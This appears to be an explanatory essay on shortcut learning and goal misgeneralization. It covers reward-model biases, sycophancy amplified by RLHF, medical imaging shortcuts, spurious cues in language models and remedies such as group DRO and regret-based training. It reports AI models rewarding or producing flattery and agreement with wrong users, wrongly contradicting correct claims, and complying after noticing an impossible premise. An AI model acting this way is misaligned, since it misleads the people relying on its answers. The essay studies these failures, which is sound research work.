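Another of their tasks resembles the brake light example. The agent carries a glass of water that ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops, calm water is a good sign of success, but the agent can produce calm water by stopping anywhere.

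The reward model learned the spurious goal in only some of five otherwise identical runs, and each method's average depended largely on how often this happened. Chen and colleagues reduced the problem by asking for rankings of the recordings that would be most informative about the reward model's weights, and sorting them into a single order. In the lava task with the moving goal, the average return rose from 3.5 to 7.2, though the statistical evidence is fairly weak with so few runs.

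### What current reward models favour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same procedure to language models. The reward model scores an answer to a prompt, and features such as length, layout and tone might mislead it.

Older reward models tended to score long answers higher, and developers have since worked hard to stop this. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the state of the art. For each school mathematics question, they compared a wrong answer of about 180 words with a correct answer of similar length and with a correct answer padded to about 480 words. The oldest model, based on a network called DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and chose the wrong answer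 more often when the correct one was padded, so their developers seem to have overcorrected.

Hedging the correct answer by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before it also reduced the models' accuracy, by an average of 22.6%.

To test whether reward models favour agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only the questions on which a model scored the correct answer highest, and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then scored the user's wrong answer highest in 24% to 63% of cases. Ignorance can't explain these errors, because the models, like the waterbird classifier on a grey background, could identify the right answer when no misleading cue was present.

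*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' preferences with people's. A language model rewrote answers to strengthen one feature while changing the rest as little as possible. Reward models and human raters then chose between the versions, with 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user, and vagueness. The reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For lists, they differed on only about 13%, because people liked lists too.

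The models' training data were a likely source of these preferences. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, raters chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when only one answer had a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one had jargon. The raters' slight preference for jargon had become a strong one in the models.

### When the raters are the source

Comparing reward models with people separates shortcuts from biases in the human labels, which otherwise look alike. The models scored jargon and vagueness much more highly than people did, as we would expect from a shortcut. They favored lists as much as people did, and flattering answers slightly less than the raters did. If a reward model favors flattery because its raters do, it has learned its labels correctly.

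Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, argue that sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken beliefs, arises mainly this way. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

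They also derive what happens next. A policy that maximises reward while staying close to the original model $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives each answer $y$ a probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose that the original model endorses a false belief 20% of the time and that agreeing replies earn one point more than correcting ones. With $\beta = 1$ the rate rises to 40%, and with $\beta = 2$ to 65%. If correcting replies earned more, the same pressure would reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues confirmed the direction with best-of-N selection, in which a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. More draws increased agreement on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and reduced it on the others.

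Some researchers suggest that feedback based on explicit rules might avoid human raters' biases, but a reward model fitted to such feedback can still reward behaviour the rules discourage. The reward model in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) is a weighted sum of named behaviours, fitted to the choices of Gemma, a language model that was following Anthropic's written constitution for its Claude models. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weights are visible, the researchers could refit the model and forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours.

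### Removing a preference

One remedy edits a finished reward model. Fein and colleagues averaged a model's internal activity over long correct answers, subtracted the average over short ones, and scaled the difference to length one, which gave a direction $p$ for length. They then removed that direction from the activity $h$ for every new answer:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

On a separate collection of answers, the method cut the correlation between length and reward in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard test for reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method also reduced the penalty for hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. A user's suggestion is sometimes good evidence about the answer, so a reward model shouldn't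 ignore it.

Other methods change the training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took answers that raters had rejected, rewrote them to add features such as jargon or padding, and trained the reward models to keep rejecting them. The models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average, mostly because of improvements on vagueness and jargon. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, the two features that the models had not overvalued before this training.

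This approach requires developers to know which shortcuts to target, a limitation that *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) acknowledges for its own method. Training on ties, pairs of answers judged equally good, may avoid this requirement. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. In their simplified version, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features.

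Take just two features, quality and length, scaled so that the squared difference between the two answers in a pair averages 1 for each. Let $\mu_c$ and $\mu_s$ be how much better and how much longer the chosen answer is on average, and let $\rho$ be the average product of the two differences. While the scores stay small, the weights settle at

$$w_{\text{quality}} \propto \frac{\mu_c - \rho\mu_s}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad w_{\text{length}} \propto \frac{\mu_s - \rho\mu_c}{1-\rho^2}$$

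Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9 and the chosen answers are better by 0.5 on average. If they are also longer by 0.45, the weight on length is zero, because the correlation with quality accounts for all the extra length. If they are longer by 0.5, quality and length each get a weight of 0.26. An extra 0.05 of length is therefore enough to make length count as much as quality, and more data of the same kind won't change that, because the averages stay the same.

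Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on spurious features is generally not zero even with unlimited data. There are exceptions. For example, if people's choices depended only on quality and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, enough data would drive the weight on length to zero, but real choices probably don't follow the formula that closely.

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers and picks the winner of each at random. A model that confidently favours the longer answer is badly wrong on half of these pairs, so training shrinks the weight on length. If a quarter of the pairs in the example were ties with the same spread of lengths, the weight on length would fall to 0.10 and the weight on quality would rise to 0.41. This works even if nobody has identified length as a problem, as long as the tied answers differ in length.

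The researchers tested this on a small Llama model that recommended hotels. In training, irrelevant details such as the size of the lobby correlated almost perfectly with the quality of the hotel. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy was 64% after ordinary training and 87% after they added 30% ties that differed strongly in those details. With the original correlation, accuracy was 92% after either kind of training. The data were synthetic, and a judge also has to decide which answers are tied. A commenter on *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper, objected that judges can only match answers on how good they look after careful inspection. The person who replied accepted that tie training can't take a model beyond that standard.

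DPO has no separate reward model, so the language model's weights determine both how it scores answers and which ones it gives. This makes a wrong reward harder to distinguish from a wrong goal. Moya and colleagues connect their result to goal misgeneralization, and the connection is closer here than for Tien and colleagues' robots, whose policies optimized a faulty reward supplied by another network.

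### When the bias moves

For most of these methods, the reported success is on fixed sets of comparisons. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, show why that isn't enough. They trained a Llama model against one of the current reward models and subtracted points for every 100 tokens (word fragments) in its answers. The answers got shorter, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, although its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Neither problem appeared without the length penalty.

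Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the pressure onto another feature, even if the true reward of every answer in the set is known. This is because the policy may produce new answers outside the set. They found that none of 30 published studies of such corrections reported the evidence needed to tell the difference. They recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models, or to select among their answers, and then checking several biases at once. *DynaCF* (2026) reports gains on three reward-model benchmarks from changing how much each comparison counts in training, but leaves tests in interactive training for later.

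A reward can also have effects where nobody applied it. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned these creatures higher than other answers to the same problem. This preference is a case of reward misspecification. But mentions also rose, by nearly the same proportion, in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, where the reward didn't apply. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because it reused the models' own outputs as training examples. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. That model's goblin mentions increased again, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

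## Systems in use: shortcuts nobody planted

OpenAI did not intend its models to mention goblins. Unplanned failures like this are harder to study than Waterbirds, because researchers don't know in advance which feature to vary. But researchers can use such failures to check whether the correlations they plant resemble those that arise on their own. Some of the best-documented cases come from medical imaging.

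### The hospital in the X-ray

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested whether a neural network trained at some hospitals would work at others. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

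The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a model gives a random image with pneumonia a higher score than a random image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two hospitals but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

The 0.931 is misleading even for the training hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The pooled score is higher because it includes pairs of images from different hospitals, which are easy to rank. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others from the NIH, so in 73% of pairs the sick patient was at Mount Sinai and the healthy one at the NIH. In another 25%, both patients were at the same hospital. A rule that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image gets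 all of the 73% right and half of the 25%:

$$0.73 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.25 \approx 0.86$$

Zech and colleagues ran this rule on their test images and got 0.861.

A network does not necessarily learn a rule that could score well. To check whether this one had, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but they varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

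| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on the usual test, but this advantage disappeared in Indiana. This is good evidence that the network used the hospital an image came from to predict pneumonia, but weaker evidence that doing so made it worse elsewhere, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, which makes the scores there imprecise. In the natural data, the network trained on both hospitals did no worse in Indiana than networks trained on either one alone, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

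A network trained only to tell the hospitals apart was right for more than 99.9% of NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right, but most regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify its source. Another network separated Mount Sinai's emergency department from its inpatient wards without error. The researchers found out why only when they looked through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of images was stored with the colours inverted.

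In Waterbirds, a bird's shape is enough to determine the label, but an X-ray alone doesn't settle whether someone has pneumonia, since doctors also consider symptoms and history. Mount Sinai's labels were also more liberal, counting cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. The hospital therefore provides information about the label that the lungs don't, and the most accurate predictor for the pooled data would use it. In D'Amour and colleagues' terms, this is at least partly a structural failure, more like the ice cream and shorts example than the coin example.

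Zech and colleagues also describe a potential shortcut that resembles the brake light. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one. A network could learn to detect the tube, which is an effect of the diagnosis. It might then miss the condition in untreated emergency patients, just as the cloned driver doesn't brake until the light is on.

### Ink, and edited X-rays

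Shortcut learning affects commercial models as well as research ones. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), by Winkler, Fink and colleagues, tested a skin cancer network approved as a medical device in Europe on three sets of images of 130 lesions each. Despite this approval, surgical ink on the skin raised the network's melanoma scores and caused more false alarms about harmless moles, according to Healio's *avoid skin markings in dermoscopic images for analysis training* (2019).

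Collecting data from similar sources doesn't always prevent shortcut learning. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models trained to detect COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. The researchers had expected fewer shortcuts in a dataset from a single region, but models trained on it also did well on images from the same source and poorly on those from other sources.

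A drop in performance at a new hospital shows that something went wrong but not why. Editing an image is more informative because it gives an experimenter almost as much control as Waterbirds does. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) adapted an image generator to add one chosen condition to a real X-ray while leaving most of the patient's anatomy unchanged. Two radiologists, one still in training, judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For the six conditions that the team kept, the intended condition appeared in 89% to 99% of cases.

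They then took normal X-rays, added one condition at a time, and recorded what four existing models predicted for the other conditions. Two were conventional networks and two, ElixrB and Ark+, were foundation models, trained on broad data for many uses. In all four, adding one condition changed the predictions for all the others. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned, in part, to detect whether a patient is ill, which in hospital data is a reasonable guide to whether the patient has any particular illness.

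Some of the effect probably comes from the image editor. When the researchers asked it for fluid in the lungs, 92% of the images showed an enlarged heart, as did 35% to 50% of the images when they asked for any other condition, so a model that reported an enlarged heart was often right. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever the researchers had added, possibly because they were reacting to traces the editor leaves in every image. These problems don't easily explain why adding fluid should make a hernia seem more likely.

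Cooke and colleagues also trained a network on a mixture of real and edited images, which largely removed the shortcut. But because each edited image had only one added condition, the edits accidentally introduced the opposite correlation, and the new network tended to miss a condition when another was present.

General-purpose models that take both images and text have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) identified 124 spurious patterns in questions about real images and found that even the best of 15 such models often relied on them.

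### Cues in the wording

The early evidence on text comes from much smaller models than those now in use. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) reviews this evidence, concentrating on models with fewer than a billion parameters. In one standard task, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Models like BERT tended to answer "contradiction" whenever the input contained a word such as "no" or "never", a pattern that the people who wrote the examples had unintentionally left in the data. The standard BERT model's accuracy fell by more than 20% on test data without the usual patterns.

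Current assistants can also pick up such patterns from the mixture of datasets that developers use to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant. Each dataset is meant to teach one behaviour, such as writing code or correcting mistakes. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that these datasets show a model that it should sometimes use a behaviour, but rarely show when it should not. The model may then decide when to use the behaviour based on other features that distinguish the datasets, such as vocabulary or format.

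One of their examples is Claude Haiku 4.5, which often denied correct sums. Asked whether 5+8=13, it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The researchers put a similar question to it in dozens of ways, 20 times each:

| Question | Share of replies denying it |
|---|---|
| Is 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is it correct that 2+5=7? | 100% |
| Is two+5=7? | 65% |
| Is it true that 2+5=7? | 0% |
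| Is (2+5)=7? | 0% |
| 2+5=7? | 0% |

The model can add, so something about the form of the question must trigger the denial, but the researchers could find no clear rule.

To look for such failures systematically, Murray and colleagues built a program that writes prompts with random combinations of features, has another model score how inappropriate each reply is, and then favours the features that led to the worst replies. The search found unwarranted contradictions in all six commercial models they tested. Of the 75 results it kept for each model, 52% were clear failures for Haiku 4.5, 23% for GPT-5.1, 12% for Gemini 3 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users meet the problem. The failures mostly persisted when the wording changed slightly, but they became much rarer for Claude models when the researchers included the standing instructions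 Anthropic publishes for them.

To find causes, the team studied Tülu 3, an assistant whose developers have released all its training data. Tülu 3 denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Its training data include about 250 questions like "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", each with an answer that rejects the premise. These examples fit both "reject false claims about inventions" and "reject any claim in this form". The researchers then trained new models after removing some of these questions or adding questions in the same form with true premises. Both changes made the models deny true facts less often, while they still rejected over 90% of false premises. The added questions are distinguishing cases, like the levels where Langosco and colleagues moved the coin.

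Outsiders can't run this experiment on Claude, GPT or Gemini because they don't have the training data. Haiku's denials may have a similar origin, or its training may have rewarded it too much for contradicting the user. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Sentence form and subject

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied whether a model can learn to answer from a sentence's grammatical pattern instead of its meaning. A model that has seen many questions built like "Where is Paris located?" may answer "France" even to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same sequence of parts of speech but makes no sense.

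They first planted a link between sentence pattern and subject by tuning OLMo 2, an open model, on facts from Wikipedia, with a different sentence pattern for each subject. The version with 13 billion parameters then relied more on the pattern than on the meaning of the sentence. It completed 94% of facts correctly in their own subject's pattern, but only 40% in another subject's pattern. When important words were replaced with their opposites and the right pattern was kept, accuracy was still 93%.

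They then looked for the same effect in models they hadn't tuned. When GPT-4o classified the sentiment of a text, its accuracy was 69% with reworded versions of familiar patterns and 36% with reworded versions of unfamiliar ones. This result is much less convincing. Since OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4o's training data, the researchers counted a pattern as familiar if the model had answered correctly with it and unfamiliar if it hadn't. A model that finds some instructions harder than others, for any reason, would show a similar gap. The researchers didn't test any models that reason at length before answering.

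### The car wash

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: if the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive there to wash your car? Most assistants recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. In a test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that even a correct answer is ambiguous. A model may say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it favours driving in general. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit removes a hidden requirement, for example by having someone go to the car wash to buy a gift card. The table shows how often some of the models chose the option that meets the requirement.

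| | Requirement applies | Requirement doesn't apply | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models tested this way applied a requirement that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. A model that generally picks the cautious option can score high on a test made up only of trick questions, so doing so is itself a shortcut. Some models also still miss real requirements. When an object had to be at the destination, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time.

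The researchers could measure the effect of distance more precisely in seven open models, because these reveal the probability of each answer. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop. A model that understood the requirement would recommend driving to the car wash at any distance. Instead, the preference for walking, $s$, fell with distance $d$ in nearly the same way for both trips:

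$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The constant $\delta$ is negative, so needing the car shifts every answer towards driving, but at short distances the shift was too small to outweigh the preference for walking in six of the seven models. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred walking only slightly even when the coffee was 10 metres away. Its score there was 0.9, so a shift of −2.5 was enough to make it negative.

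The waterbird classifier's score was similarly a sum of contributions from the bird and the background. Both systems respond to the intended feature, but a more salient one can outweigh it. The comparison covers only inputs and outputs, because Li and colleagues didn't examine the networks' internal workings, and the training data that made short distances favour walking are unknown.

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) uses much stronger cues. Each of its 1,145 questions asks for a plan or calculation that rests on something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounds it with irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the 12 models tested, but it rejected the impossible premise only 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. Models could often supply the relevant fact when asked without the distracting task, so missing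 knowledge isn't the main reason they failed. Some models noticed the problem and complied anyway, as GLM-5.1 did in 86% of the cases where it recognised the trap.

These percentages can't be read as everyday error rates either, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the questions until a strong model failed and kept the ones it failed. Scores also depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the best score on Li and colleagues' pairs, slightly above the human raters' score, but avoided only 14.4% of Wu and colleagues' traps.

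### Has scale helped?

Kirk and Krueger argued in 2022 that larger networks and more data would not be enough to stop models relying on misleading correlations. Comparing successive commercial models is a poor test of this, because their developers change the data and training methods along with the size, and often publish none of them. Families of open models that differ mainly in size provide a better test. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) used two older families, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, to measure how readily models repeat what appears in their prompts. The table shows its results alongside those of the studies above.

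| Cue | Models, by number of parameters | What happened with size |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in the prompt | Cerebras-GPT, 111 million to 13 billion; Pythia, 410 million to 12 billion | The largest were four times as resistant as the smallest |
| Irrelevant words in the prompt | The same | The largest were twice as prone to copy them |
| Sentence pattern linked to a subject | OLMo 2, 1, 7 and 13 billion | Accuracy in the wrong pattern fell by 51, 41 and 54 points |
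| Three accidental patterns in the tuning data | Tülu 3, 8, 70 and 405 billion | Most consistent in the smallest, but clear in all three |
| Short distance to the car wash | Six open models, 4 to 32 billion | No steady change |

Larger models do rely less on some misleading cues. Du and colleagues' review reports that larger versions of BERT lost less accuracy on unfamiliar data than smaller ones. In the OLMo 2 experiment, accuracy on facts reworded into a new sentence structure rose from 53% in the smallest model to 84% in the largest, as long as the wording stayed within the right subject. Size seems to help with cues that a better grasp of meaning would expose, such as a false claim. It helps much less when the tuning data consistently support a link, presumably because a larger model learns that link just as well. The Tülu 3 comparison is the most relevant to current assistants, since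 its largest version has 405 billion parameters and all three versions learned from the same tuning examples.

Newer commercial models don't always score higher on Wu and colleagues' traps. Claude Opus improved from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, and GPT improved from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored below the older R1's 23.8%. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these tests, so models released since July 2026 may do better.

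So far, Kirk and Krueger's prediction has held up for several kinds of cue, but mostly not for the reason they gave. Their argument was about missing variables, like the symptoms that the pneumonia data left out. But Haiku had all the information it needed to check a sum, and the car wash question mentions the car. Tülu 3's mistake about the lightning rod came from missing examples, and adding a few of the right kind reduced it without changing the model's size.

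## Remedies as a test: does what fixes a shortcut fix a goal?

Adding distinguishing cases has helped with both a shortcut and a proxy goal. It made Tülu 3 deny fewer true facts, and placing coins randomly in 2% of training levels made Langosco and colleagues' agent run past the coin much less often. This is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because more varied data help with most failures of generalization. A more informative test is whether specialised remedies carry over, such as those that make better use of a few distinguishing cases or that work when none are labelled.

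### Giving the rare cases more weight

Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds to test an alternative to minimising the average error. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) instead minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \max_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of training images in group $g$. A classifier that uses only the background has an average training error rate of 0.05, but its error rate on waterbirds over land, which group DRO tries to reduce, is 1.

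The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. During training, it raises the weights of the groups with large errors, rescales all the weights to add up to one, and updates the network on each example in proportion to its group's weight.

Group DRO doesn't work well if the network can memorise its training data. A network that fits every training image has almost no error in any group, so even the largest group error is close to zero and there is nothing left to correct. With standard settings, group DRO reached only 76.9% accuracy in the worst group on new images. A heavy penalty on large parameters, which had made ordinary training much worse, raised this to 84.6%. With the penalty, the network can't fit every training image, so the training method affects which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary training got only 35.7% of the worst group's training images right, while group DRO got 97.5% of them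 right.

Small groups are also easier to memorise, so Sagawa and colleagues added a term proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's error, where $n_g$ is the group's size. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Adding the term raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training and 88.0% for sampling every group equally often. Its average accuracy was lower than ordinary training's, at 93.5% against 97.0%. Equal sampling is less reliable because some groups are harder to learn. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, its worst-group accuracy was 64.8%, slightly below the 66.4% for ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

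Like invariant prediction, group DRO needs labels that divide up the training data. Someone must already suspect the background and record it for every image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid most of this work by letting a first network find the exceptions. They train it in the ordinary way for a limited time and collect the set $E$ of training images that it gets wrong. They then train a second network, counting each image in $E$ $\lambda$ times:

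$$\lambda \sum_{(x,y) \in E} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \sum_{(x,y) \notin E} \ell(\theta; x, y)$$

The method relies on the shortcut being easier to learn than the exceptions. Early in training, a network has learned to use the background but hasn't yet memorised the images where the background misleads it, so its mistakes tend to be on those images. On Waterbirds, $E$ contained 87.5% of the waterbirds on land.

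More than half of the images in $E$ showed waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. They were probably in $E$ because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training data. Removing these images lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. The method therefore corrects for a shortage of waterbirds as well as for the misleading backgrounds.

The table shows how the second network compared with the alternatives in Liu and colleagues' tests.

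| Method | Images that need group labels | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Validation set only | 97.3% | 72.6% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation set only | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO | Training and validation sets | 93.5% | 91.4% |

The validation set is a separate collection of images used to choose settings, such as how long to train the first network. About 120 images with group labels were enough for this. When Liu and colleagues instead chose the settings by average accuracy, which requires no group labels, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5%. So someone still has to know what the shortcut is, though they can label far fewer images.

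### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose a similar change for agents. Instead of the average return, they use regret, which is the gap between the return a policy gets on a level and the best return obtainable there:

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

As before, $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return under the intended goal $R$. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best return for the intended goal. A share $\alpha$ of training levels are $C$-distinguishing, as are a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets in deployment.

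Their first theorem is the proof that ordinary training can produce a proxy goal if $\alpha$ is small enough. The resulting policy pursues the proxy perfectly, and its returns satisfy

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \alpha$$

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{use}}) < \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{use}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda_{\text{train}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{use}}$ are the two mixes of levels. With returns between 0 and 1 and 1% distinguishing levels, a pure proxy-seeker loses at most 0.01 on average in training. Suppose that 90% of levels in use are distinguishing and that it falls more than 0.8 short on each of them. It then loses more than 0.72 on average.

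The second theorem concerns a policy that minimises its regret on the mix of levels that is worst for it:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\Lambda} G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

Any policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return in use, whatever the mix of levels. The theorem assumes that a policy can observe which level it is on, so a single policy could play every level perfectly, and the minimum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on the worst mix, and so on every mix. The proxy-seeker doesn't qualify, because its regret could rise from 0.01 to as much as 1 on a mix of only distinguishing levels.

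Group DRO also minimises a maximum, so both methods give a failure full weight however rarely it occurs. But regret compares a policy's return with the best return achievable on that level, so an impossible level produces zero regret even though every policy's return is low. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the worst-case return instead can still lead to goal misgeneralization when some levels offer little reward to any policy. Group DRO measures plain error, so a group of unusually blurry photographs could probably dominate its objective in the same way.

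### Three mazes, and a misjudged regret

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on the same three games in which ordinary training had needed about 10% of levels to be distinguishing ones, or 1% when the cheese was usually on a dish. They compared ordinary training with two methods that store and train on levels where the agent has high regret. The simpler one, prioritized level replay, finds new levels only by sampling from the original mix. The other, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to stored levels.

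In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods generalised correctly with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with fewer. ACCEL with exact regrets did well in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers tried, down to one level in 100,000. ACCEL's edits could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, so both methods needed at least a few in the original mix. When the researchers allowed edits that could create distinguishing levels, ACCEL could prevent the failure even when the original mix contained none.

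Exact regrets require a program that can solve each level, which developers won't usually have. The practical alternative estimates the best possible return as the highest return the agent has ever achieved on that level:

$$\hat{G}(\pi;\theta) = \hat{V}_{\text{highest so far}}(\theta) - \hat{V}_{\text{latest}}(\pi;\theta)$$

This failed in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL with estimated regrets did worse than ordinary training. Suppose the best possible return on a maze is 2.5, but the agent has always got 1.5 because it wastes time collecting keys. Its estimated regret is then zero, so there is no reason to choose that maze for training. Distinguishing mazes in this game have few chests, so the agent is unlikely to do very well on one by luck.

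The success of the regret methods in the other cases supports only part of the claim of a shared mechanism. It confirms that classifiers and agents are both vulnerable because an average can hide rare failures. But the second theorem makes no assumption about which goals an agent finds easy to learn. It would hold even if agents and classifiers had opposite biases, so it provides no evidence about step two. Researchers also first promoted regret-based training as a way to make agents learn faster and cope with harder levels, not as a treatment for shortcuts.

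Some details of the remedy don't carry over either. The regret methods update their store of levels throughout training. When Liu and colleagues similarly updated their set of misclassified images every 10 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.1%. A game can keep generating new levels, but a classifier sees the same few exceptions repeatedly. Accuracy may have fallen because the classifier soon memorised these exceptions, after which its mistakes no longer identified them.

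### Learning both rules and asking which one is meant

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, address a harder problem, where the training data contain no exceptions to give weight to. Their version of Waterbirds leaves out every mismatched image, so the bird and the background both predict the label perfectly. Their method learns a rule for each and then uses additional information to choose the intended one.

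The network has two last layers, or heads, that share all the earlier layers. Training pushes both heads to label the training images correctly. It also uses a second set of images from the setting where people will use the classifier. These images have no labels, but their birds and backgrounds often don't match. On these, training pushes the two heads to give statistically independent answers by reducing their mutual information:

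$$I(f_1, f_2) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabelled images for which the first head predicts $a$ and the second predicts $b$, and $p(a)$ and $p(b)$ are the shares for each head on its own.

Suppose all four combinations of bird and background are equally common. If both heads use the background, they always agree, so two of the four possible pairs of answers each have probability 1/2 and the other two never occur. The mutual information is then $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If one head uses the bird and the other uses the background, each pair has probability 1/4 and the mutual information is zero.

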